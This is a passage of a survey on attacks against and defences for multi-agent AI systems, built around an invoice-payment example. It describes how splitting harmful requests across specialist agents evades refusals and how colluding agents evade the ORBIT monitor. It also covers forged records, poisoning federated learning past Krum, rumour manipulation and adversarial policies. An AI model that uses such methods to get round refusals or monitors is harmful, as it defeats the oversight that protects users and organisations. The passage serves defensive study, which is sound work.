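Multi-CaMeL stopped those nine as well, but it considerably reduced useful work. GPT-4.1 completed 78% of the harmless tasks without CaMeL and 25% with multi-CaMeL. Newer models lost less. Fable 5 refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks, so its figures are hard to interpret. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, multi-CaMeL lowered its completion rate from 91% to 84%, no further than separate protection already had. On a second collection,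 of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, separate protection lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. Sometimes a subordinate couldn't find what its parent had asked for and returned something similar, such as readings from a different period, and the parent's program continued as if it had the right data. In the office example, a reader agent that couldn't find the March invoice might send April's instead.

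With a current model, the office would complete perhaps a fifth fewer tasks in order to prevent attacks that rarely succeed in this test. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, since a clerk can take over a failed task but the office may never recover a stolen payment.

The guarantee covers only trees of agents, not groups that share a memory or talk as equals, so the office's common memory would need its own protocol. The argument for multi-CaMeL also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency on untrusted data, but the current interpreter has a known gap. If a program sets a value inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, the interpreter may keep labelling that value as trusted, particularly when the program doesn't take the branch.

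### How dividing a job hides its purpose

Control-flow integrity does not protect against a malicious user, because the plan is supposed to follow the user's request. The only safeguard in the models is that an agent may recognise the request as harmful and refuse. In the browser tasks of Hagag and colleagues, that safeguard weakened when an orchestrator divided the work among four specialist agents, and GPT-4o completed 31% of harmful tasks, up from 10%.

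Delegation alone did not have this effect. The study also tried three designs in which the orchestrator passed the work to a single assistant, and these completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than an agent working alone. GPT-4o refused at the planning stage in 82% to 94% of tasks in these designs, compared with 75% when it worked alone. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this kind of delegation concentrates the judgement in the orchestrator, which has to work through the whole task, where the harm is visible.

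An orchestrator with specialists mostly divides a task and assigns the parts. Suppose a dishonest clerk asks the office's system to create a false supplier and pay it. A single agent would have to plan the entire fraud. An orchestrator might instead ask one specialist to fill in a form with a name and an account number, a second to press "save", and a third to pay the newest supplier on the list. Honest clerks make each of these requests every day, so a specialist has no reason to refuse.

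The number of specialists mattered less than their presence. GPT-4o completed 38% of the harmful tasks with two specialists and 27% with three. A model's ability to recognise harm from a fragment mattered more. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7% in any arrangement.

On coding tasks, some refusals moved to a later stage. GPT-4o refused 84% of the harmful requests in planning when it worked alone, but only 14% when it worked with three specialists. The specialists then refused another 39% once they saw what they had to write. The purpose of malicious code is easier to recognize than the purpose of a click. When the agents worked in a fixed sequence of designing, writing, reviewing and testing, refusals in planning fell to 8%, probably because a harmful request that has passed through a design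 stage looks like an ordinary specification to the next agent.

Showing every agent the full history, as a remedy for hidden context, helped in only one of the six combinations of task and layout that Hagag and colleagues tested. It reduced the share of harmful tasks that were completed from 20.6% to 15% for coding agents that talked to one another directly, but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% for coding agents under an orchestrator. The history may help agents notice a harmful pattern, but it also helps them coordinate the work. Differences of this size on 160 tasks could partly be chance, so they are a poor basis for choosing a design.

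### Pieces that are harmless until they meet

The requests in that study were openly harmful before the orchestrator divided them. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that sound routine from the start. In one, an employee asks the system to keep customer account data up to date in an online reporting service so that board members can see it on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with automatic updates. Each step is normal office work, but together they put personal data on an outside service without the agreement that company policy requires. Other requests combine personnel records that staff may consult separately but that identify individuals when joined.

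Of 14 such requests, 10 led to plans that the study counted as successful attacks, although every step passed the safety filters. The study also offers a proof that better filters for single steps cannot close this gap. This claim is true almost by definition, because a filter that correctly judges one step at a time will accept every step that is acceptable by itself.

Ahad and colleagues report that a checker that reads the whole plan caught all 10 attacks without false alarms, but it could not have missed one, because a plan counted as a successful attack only if that same checker had flagged it. A separate set of fixed rules that traced where data would go flagged 9 of the 10, which is better evidence that checking the whole plan can work. The filters also looked for general signs of harm, such as hate speech or hacking attempts, rather than breaches of one company's data policy. A reviewer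 who knew the policy might have stopped the reporting request before any orchestrator divided it.

The pieces can also come from different places. The attack by Arif and colleagues needed a phrase from the user to reach an agent with a tampered hidden prompt. On three small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters), it succeeded in an average of 23% to 33% of trials before the researchers optimised where the pieces were placed, and 60% to 65% afterwards. Filters that had caught a fair share of the original attacks caught far fewer of the optimised ones. In one arrangement, though, the hidden prompt set off the behaviour in half the trials on its own and in all of them when combined with the user's phrase.

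Someone can also combine models outside any system that a single organisation runs. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked models for programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, was willing but seldom produced a program that worked. The researchers then had Claude write a secure program and Llama add the flaw. Together the models succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, as judged by another model, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Claude had only answered an ordinary programming question, so its developer could not have prevented the result by training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably.

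These models are now old, and some of the weaker ones didn't need much help. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases by itself and about 50% with Claude's code. But the argument applies whenever the same person can use both a capable model that refuses harmful work and a less capable one that doesn't.

### A careful orchestrator with a careless reader

Commercial products often pair a strong orchestrator with weaker agents, since a cheap model can read many files while an expensive one makes the decisions. A company might expect the orchestrator to make up for the weaker agents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this arrangement in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI.

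They gave the agents a store of invented historical records and 180 questions about them. For each question, the store held one genuine record with the right answer and at least one forgery supporting a wrong answer. Each forgery gave itself away in two respects. Its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. The strong model either read the files itself or had to send a subordinate to read them. The table shows how many of the 180 questions ended with the forger's answer:

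| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker reader | Strong model with equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a note from a supposed expert | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a note from a supposed expert | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The last column is the important control. Delegating the reading to an agent as capable as the orchestrator did almost no harm, so the damage came from using a weaker reader. Delegation also caused no errors when the store contained no forgeries.

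In the Claude Code experiment with five forged documents, the orchestrator, a strong model, noticed the missing catalogue information every time it opened the files itself. When a weaker model read the files for it, the summary mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator accepted the false answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the summary left the problem out. It also did so in 21 of the 96 cases where the summary mentioned the problem, so it was less careful with a report than with the document. It took about half as many steps when it delegated, which may mean it checked less, but the experiment can't separate that from the other effects of delegation.

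The title overstates the rule a little. With five forged documents, the combined system made 75 errors and the weak reader alone made 136, so the orchestrator caught some of the weak reader's errors. The effect also depends on the forgery. A simple notice of correction fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 cases even without a subordinate, so delegation could hardly make the result worse. Repeated runs of the same question gave different answers 13% of the time, so the exact counts would change in another test.

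The agents accepted false statements that looked like ordinary records and contained no instructions. They resisted explicit instructions to automated readers everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them. Multi-CaMeL would not help against these forgeries, since a forged account number can pass through the data channel as easily as a genuine one.

The two studies support opposite designs. Peters-Gill and colleagues keep documents away from the planner so that it can't follow instructions in them, while Wang and Mannby's orchestrators caught forgeries because they read the documents themselves. The invoice office could get some of both benefits by using a strong model as the quarantined reader. It would compare the invoice with the supplier's earlier ones and return only "consistent", "inconsistent" or "unsure" to the orchestrator. A thief might still trick the reader into returning the wrong word,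 but could not use it to pass along a new instruction.

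## Can a group of agents withstand hostile members?

A careless reader agent passes on a forgery by mistake, but a supplier's agent that talks to the office over A2A might lie on purpose, and might tell the orchestrator one thing and the payments agent another. This is a *Byzantine fault*, in which a participant may behave arbitrarily, including telling different lies to different peers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and have traitors among them. Its practical purpose was to work out how to build a reliable computer from several processors when some may fail.

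### Why three are not enough

Suppose the orchestrator sends an order, "pay" or "hold", to two checking agents, A and B. One of the three agents is hostile, and the others don't know which. Honest recipients should all act on the same order, and if the orchestrator is honest, that should be the order it sent.

A receives "pay" from the orchestrator, but B reports having received "hold". There are two possible explanations:

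- B is lying. The honest orchestrator told both of them to pay, so A has to pay.
- The orchestrator is lying. It told A to pay and B to hold, and B is reporting this truthfully.

A sees the same messages in both cases, so it has to pay in both. But if the orchestrator is lying, the same reasoning applied to B means that B has to hold. The two honest agents then do opposite things, so no rule can protect a group of three from one traitor.

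A fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients repeats the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one recipient lies, each honest recipient has two true copies and one false one. If the orchestrator lies, all three recipients are honest and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision. They can agree in advance to hold if there is no majority.

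In general, surviving f Byzantine faults this way takes n participants, where

n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven participants can therefore tolerate two traitors, but the method in the paper then uses 6 + 6×5 + 6×5×4 = 156 messages to deliver a single order.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. If the orchestrator signs both "pay" and "hold", the recipients can compare the two orders and see that it lied. Lamport and colleagues showed that honest participants can then agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are. But a signature only proves who sent a message. A hostile reviewer can still sign a false opinion, so a vote on whether an invoice is genuine needs enough honest reviewers to outvote the hostile ones.

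### One attacker with many names

The bound counts participants, so it fails if one attacker can join several times. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this attack its name. Five honest agents can tolerate two hostile ones, because 7 = 3×2 + 1. If an attacker who controls both hostile agents registers a third, the group has eight members, but it would need ten to tolerate three hostile ones.

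Without a central authority, a system could make each newcomer solve a difficult puzzle, but Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as ten members. If newcomers don't all solve their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create as many identities as it likes. The system could instead ask existing members to vouch for new ones, but if a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three hostile members can admit any number of fakes. Douceur concluded that large systems need a trusted authority to establish which identities are distinct, even if it is an indirect one, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses.

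One owner can easily start a hundred copies of an AI agent under different names. A valid signature on each agent card would not show that the cards have different owners. Some agents also create others while they work. Yang and colleagues point out that the share of hostile members can therefore change during a run, so a promise to withstand a certain fraction of them is incomplete without rules on who counts as a member. The invoice office could give each supplier under contract one vote, however many agents that supplier runs.

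### Honest members that don't follow the rules

The classical results also assume that messages arrive, that recipients know who sent them and can detect a missing one, and that honest participants follow the algorithm exactly. The last assumption is the hardest to meet with language models.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained it to the others and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all honest agents finished with the same number and one of them had started with it.

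Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded when no agents were hostile. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and larger groups succeeded less often. Just mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one made success much less likely, but the groups usually failed by running out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. An attacker in the invoice office might therefore find it easier to block every payment than to redirect one. The hostile agents in this experiment had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than the traitors in the generals' problem.

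In Anand and Pappas (2026), *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 15 honest agents running a small Llama model played a similar game. In theory, they could tolerate seven hostile agents, because 15 + 7 = 3×7 + 1, but they often failed with fewer. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that a suitable algorithm exists but does not guarantee that a group of language models will carry it out.

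Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to filter the proposals passed between agents. If there were f hostile agents, the filter removed the f lowest and f highest proposals before each honest agent chose its next number. With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every trial. In one set of ten trials with two hostile agents, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of hostile agents.

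The hostile agents in these trials pushed towards the ends of the range and did not know about the filter. An agent that proposed harmful values inside the honest range could get past it. Sorting also works only for numbers, but real groups of agents often have to agree on a plan or a written answer.

Two methods try to extend the idea to text. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) has some agents write answers and others score them, then combines the scores with a rule that limits the influence of hostile scorers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent assesses for itself how reliable the answers it receives are, because a hostile agent can falsely claim to be confident. Both methods rely on models to judge the answers, so they can fail if the honest judges share a weakness.

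### Five reviewers, one mistake

Suppose the office asks five reviewer agents to check each invoice and follows the majority. A doctored invoice fools each reviewer with probability 0.1. If the reviewers fail independently, the chance that at least three are fooled is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. If all five run on the same model and always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single reviewer.

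A partial overlap does nearly as much damage. Suppose a shared weakness makes all five reviewers miss the same 5% of doctored invoices. They fail independently on the rest, and each reviewer's total error rate is 10%. The majority then misses about 5.1% of doctored invoices, almost all because of the shared weakness. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not fix this. The Byzantine bound doesn't protect against it either, because it assumes a limit on how many members are faulty at once.

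The same problem arises in ordinary software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program decided whether radar signals showed a threat that required launching an interceptor. In a million tests, 23 of the 27 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some tests, eight failed together. The students also largely agreed on which parts had been hardest, which suggests that difficult parts of a problem can lead people to make the same mistakes.

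Language models share many more errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

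k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected for nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge was right more often than the majority. People also disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

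The pattern appears on other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

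Voting can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check labels for online shops. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups with equally capable but less diverse ones. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, they also gave slightly fewer right answers and more often reached no majority. That would suit the office if invoices without a majority decision go to a clerk.

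Most of these studies measured accidental errors, but an attacker will look for the invoices that fool every reviewer. Attacks designed for one model often work on others. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports early experiments in which committees drawn from one model family reduced the success of prompt injection much less than mixed committees did. Members that secretly coordinate also stop providing independent evidence.

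### Agreement on something untrue

Even a perfect agreement algorithm only ensures that honest members use the same information. Lamport and colleagues noted that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, all the processors will agree on it. Similarly, if the timber supplier's agent gives every reviewer the same false account number, the reviewers can follow the algorithm exactly and still approve the theft.

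One hostile member can do a lot of damage when the others depend on what it knows. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave agents separate pieces of evidence that they had to combine. Honest groups could work out the facts, but they were much worse at it when one agent with a key piece lied. Honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the liar had left. With added members who had no evidence of their own, groups agreed on the false answer less often, but they became uncertain instead of finding the right one.

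Deception can also cancel the benefit of having a group. In a *mixture of agents*, several models draft answers and other models combine them. Berdoz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic in which one deceptive agent eliminated the improvement from this arrangement.

The attacker may not need to lie. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that promotes a rumour using only true statements. One model selects facts and drafts a story, a second splits the story into a sequence of posts, and a third checks the facts and prompts revisions. Fake accounts then publish the posts, which never state the rumour as an established fact.

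In one case, the posts reported that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present early in the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and later that he had died. Neither fact shows who died first, but all five agents that read the posts accepted that he was the first victim, as did a judge model that saw the posts and the agents' reports.

The researchers tested 1,090 rumours from six news events on 14 models, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. With a majority vote among five agents, acceptance was still 60% to 75%, depending on the group of models, and adding a judge left it at 58% to 70%. The five agents had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence. An earlier version of the work, *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that models specialised in reasoning were more susceptible, perhaps because they do more to connect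 the facts.

These figures count beliefs that the posts did not justify, and some of the rumours may have been true. Producing the effect also took some effort, since a single agent with one prompt achieved only 26.8% acceptance on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, compared with 77.0% for the full system. But checking each statement for accuracy would not stop the attack, because every statement is accurate. A reviewer would have to check whether the evidence establishes the link between them.

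### Learning from many contributors

Hostile members can also interfere with training. In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. A central server sends out the current weights, each organisation calculates how its own data would change them, and the server combines these updates. The invoice office could train a better invoice classifier this way with six other companies.

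The obvious way to combine updates is to average them, but a single hostile contributor can then choose the result. Suppose six honest companies each want to raise a certain weight by 1, and the seventh wants the average to be −5. It sends

7 × (−5) − 6 = −41

and the average of the seven updates is exactly −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for any weighted average in which every contributor counts, and for all the weights at once. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates cannot hit the target exactly, but can still wreck the model by sending an enormous number.

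Another possible rule is to choose the update closest to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat this rule. One sends an extreme update that moves the centre of the group away from the honest values, and the other sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then chooses.

One solution, *Krum*, ignores updates that are far from the others. If there are n contributors and up to f are hostile, Krum takes each update, finds the n − f − 2 others closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then uses the update with the lowest total. The method requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so it can tolerate two hostile contributors out of seven.

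Suppose the five honest companies propose changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 to a weight, and the hostile ones propose −40 and −41. Krum compares each update with its three nearest neighbours. The score for 1.0 is

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09

which is the lowest. The hostile updates both score more than 3,000, so Krum ignores them.

A subtler attacker sends updates close to the honest ones. If both hostile companies send 0.7, the score for 0.8 falls to 0.06, so Krum chooses 0.8 instead of 1.0. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and for every weight.

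Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this idea into an attack. In each round, they calculated the hostile updates that would push the model as far as possible opposite to its normal direction while still getting past the server's rule. When the server used Krum, the attack raised the error rate of a network for recognizing handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. Variants also worked against Bulyan, a rule based on Krum, and against the *median* and the *trimmed mean*, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight.

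Krum's proof assumes that honest updates vary little compared with the change the model needs, a condition that is harder to meet in models with more weights. It also assumes that all honest contributors draw their data from the same source, but a timber merchant and a hospital receive very different invoices. Malicious updates are harder to tell apart from honest ones when the honest ones differ more. Even where a proof holds, it may limit the long-run error only up to a constant factor, which can be large in practice.

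Fang and colleagues also tried having the server test each update on its own examples and discard any update that made the model worse. This stopped some attacks designed for the trimmed mean, but not the ones designed for Krum. Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum, because it performs better. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum limits how far attackers can move the result, though they can still move it within that limit.

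### Opponents who attack by playing

Some attackers follow the ordinary rules of a game or negotiation and look for behaviour that the other agent handles badly. They never send false messages or alter the training data. Such a strategy is called an *adversarial policy*.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers against simulated two-legged robots that had already learned to compete. In one game, a runner tried to get past a blocker controlled by the attacker. The attacker won about 86% of the time, often without touching the runner. The attacker fell over and lay in a strange position, and the runner lost its balance. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time. The attacker therefore won by changing what the runner saw, much as an altered image fools a classifier, though it could do this only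 by moving its own body.

The runners were not especially good athletes, but much stronger agents can be vulnerable too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker could query KataGo's network during its own training. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

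In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair and two others by training new attackers against each:

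| Repair | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring trick | 91% |
| Several rounds of finding a new attack and training against it | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the repairs worked well against the old attacks, but none withstood the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. KataGo had learned to counter particular versions of the ring but not the general principle behind them.

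Go should be one of the easier games to defend because its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. If the invoice office let an agent bargain with suppliers, a supplier could search in the same way for a sequence of offers that leads the agent to accept a bad price. The supplier could do this with genuine offers and without breaking any rule of the negotiation.

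## Which defences work at which level?

Most defences for ordinary software, from passwords to backups, still help when an attacker targets a model or the messages between agents, but they often help less, and some do nothing. In the table, a defence *holds* if it does its usual job, *weakens* if it does only part of it, and *fails* if it gives no real protection. *Sandboxing* means running a program in an environment isolated from the rest of the system.

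| Defence | Software level | Model level | Interaction level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and signed messages | Holds: strangers cannot pose as a known sender | Fails: a model can misread a genuine document | Weakens: a hijacked agent signs harmful messages correctly |
| Encryption | Holds: eavesdroppers cannot read the data | Fails: the model has to read the decrypted text, attack included | Weakens: the agents at each end still read and pass on the attack |
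| Least privilege | Holds: a stolen account has few powers | Holds: a fooled model can use only the tools it has | Weakens: an agent can ask another with more powers |
| Sandboxing | Holds: a bad program cannot reach other files | Weakens: it contains harmful code but not false answers | Weakens: messages have to leave the sandbox |
| Input checking | Holds where inputs have a strict format | Weakens: attackers can reword an instruction endlessly | Weakens: harmless-looking messages can combine into an attack |
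| Patching | Holds: an update removes the flaw | Weakens: retraining may miss variants and change other behaviour | Weakens: every agent has to adopt a repaired protocol |
| Testing | Holds: replaying an attack shows whether the repair works | Weakens: clean trials reveal little about the next attack | Fails if testers check each agent alone |
| Redundancy | Holds for broken machines, weakens for shared programming errors | Weakens: different models make the same mistakes | Weakens: members can collude, or one attacker can pose as many |
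| Logging | Holds: records show which account did what | Weakens: records show an answer but not its cause | Weakens: separate logs hide an attack that crosses agents |
| Recovery | Holds: staff can restore a clean backup | Weakens: earlier weights may have the same weakness | Weakens: copies and permissions survive in other agents |

Chu offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. But a control can limit an attack without detecting it, which is why least privilege still works at the model level.

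### A valid signature on a harmful message

An agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If all the office's agents sign their messages, a stranger can no longer pose as the orchestrator. But if the real orchestrator orders a transfer because of the thief's invoice, it signs the order with its own key, and the payments agent finds the signature valid. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) note in *MESA* that authentication cannot show whether a sender has been compromised or whether its message is true. The signature still helps afterwards by showing which agent issued the order.

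Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading an invoice, but it also protects the hidden line inside. It may also fail to conceal which agents in a system communicate with each other, since Yang and colleagues cite an attack that infers this.

### Permissions that lose their purpose

Least privilege is a weaker defence when agents act for one another. A clerk asks the orchestrator to pay one timber invoice, the orchestrator asks the payments agent for a transfer, and the payments agent presents an *access token*, a digital pass, to the bank. The bank can confirm that this agent may transfer money, but not that the clerk meant to pay this supplier for this invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the *transitive delegation problem*, in which the action is authenticated but no longer tied to the original authorisation.

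Permissions can also spread by accident. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a checking agent that inherits permission to carry out the work it was supposed to check.

OAuth is a common standard for letting one application act for a user in another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that an OAuth token can record who is acting for whom, but that the standard does not narrow the permissions at each step or take account of what the agent has already done.

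*Delegation tokens*, which resemble Hardy's capabilities, are meant to keep the purpose attached to the permission. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes putting the purpose, the spending budget and the rules for further delegation in the signed token. A service can then check the whole chain of delegation to confirm that each agent passed on the same limits or tighter ones.

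In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token names an agent, an action, a resource, a declared intent, an expiry time and a budget of calls. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. An agent may issue a child token, marked ′, only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

For example, the clerk could give the orchestrator a token for three transfers to the timber supplier's recorded account, valid until 5 p.m., with d = 1. The orchestrator could then give the payments agent a token for one transfer to the same account, valid until noon, with d = 0, so the payments agent could not delegate further. Before each transfer, ordinary code would compare the request with the token, so it would refuse the thief's account number even if all three agents had accepted it as correct.

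*SentinelAgent* (2026) also stores the user's intent in each token, along with a cryptographic hash of the previous token. An inspector can follow the hashes back to the first token, which must come from a human. Such checks can add little delay. *AIP* (2026), which uses delegation tokens with both MCP and A2A, accounted for 0.086% of the response time in one multi-agent system and rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

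Deciding what the token should allow is harder. If the clerk's token permits any transfer from the office's account, the thief's transfer passes every check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats it as an open question how to describe a task precisely enough for a machine but still understandably for the user. Some systems let a model choose the permissions that seem to fit the task, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). Cryptography then stops later agents from widening those permissions, but it cannot correct a first choice that was too broad.

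### Limiting and watching the connections

Some defences act on the connections between agents. The simplest is to limit which agents can communicate with each other. The reader agent has to send invoices to the orchestrator but does not need to contact the payments agent, so the office can remove that link.

More links can sometimes make a group of agents safer, though. Li and colleagues tested groups of agents that handled refunds and warranty claims, replacing the messages on one link at a time with false information. The attacks succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only about 10% when every agent could talk to every other. More links gave the agents more chances to notice and correct the false information. But more links would also give a self-copying instruction more ways to spread, so the best layout depends on which attack the office fears more.

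An *anomaly detector* compares traffic with a description of what is normal. It might flag an unexpected recipient, a burst of messages or a skipped approval. It works best against attacks that change the route messages take. It could miss the timber invoice, which would travel from the reader to the orchestrator to the payments agent, as every invoice does.

A monitor can also examine what each agent does. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of coding agents. A model that judged one action at a time reduced the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. Two colluding agents still succeeded 30% of the time, because each agent's actions could look harmless separately. A monitor that also remembered earlier actions did no better, at 34%. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an adaptive attacker controlling one agent would probably succeed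 more than 12% of the time.

Detecting an attack that crosses several agents requires a joint record. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when each agent's safeguards keep separate records, nobody can connect the violations. But a joint record is also useful to attackers, so the office has to protect its logs as carefully as its invoices. In one example, the record shows that disrupting a research agent would affect four of the system's five agents, while disrupting the writing agent would affect only that agent.

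The office can *quarantine* a suspected agent by blocking its messages, its access to the common memory and its tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that blocking a message before it arrives may prevent a change to memory that would be hard to undo. Cancelling permissions requires care when several users share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that cancels one delegation but lets the agent keep working as long as it has another, independent authorisation.

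### Cleaning up after an attack

Quarantine stops further spread but does not remove what other agents have already copied, and a rollback repairs only the copies that somebody has found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists where an attack's influence may remain: memories, summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, stored plans, shared files and anything sent outside the system.

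Records of where each memory came from make those copies easier to find. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to clean an agent's memory after planting 30 false or harmful entries in it. The score rewarded removing those entries, preventing their return and keeping useful memories. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. The best method, which deleted every entry that came from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because it searched for injections and leaked secrets rather than plausible falsehoods.

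Careless cleaning also removes harmless memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) reports that agents passed the test for removing the poison in 86.3% of cases, but the test for preserving harmless memories in only 62.5%. If the office deleted every note about the timber supplier, it would lose the delivery terms along with the thief's number.

Repairing an agent's memory does not undo the decisions the agent has already based on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a system that records which memories influenced which actions, then disables the faulty memories and reruns only the affected steps. Rerunning steps could correct a draft report, but it could not recover money already transferred.

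Little research has measured how well these defences work. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found only 27 with any means of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### Four defences together

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, published in September 2026, Paul and Nandy measured four defences, separately and together, on a system of six agents that analysed company filings. The attacks entered through the user's request, tool output, messages between agents, or the way the orchestrator coordinated the work. Before adding the defences, the researchers had only instructed the agents to reject unauthorised requests.

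| Defence added | User's request | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on every agent's inputs and outputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Separate tool permissions for each role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
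| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

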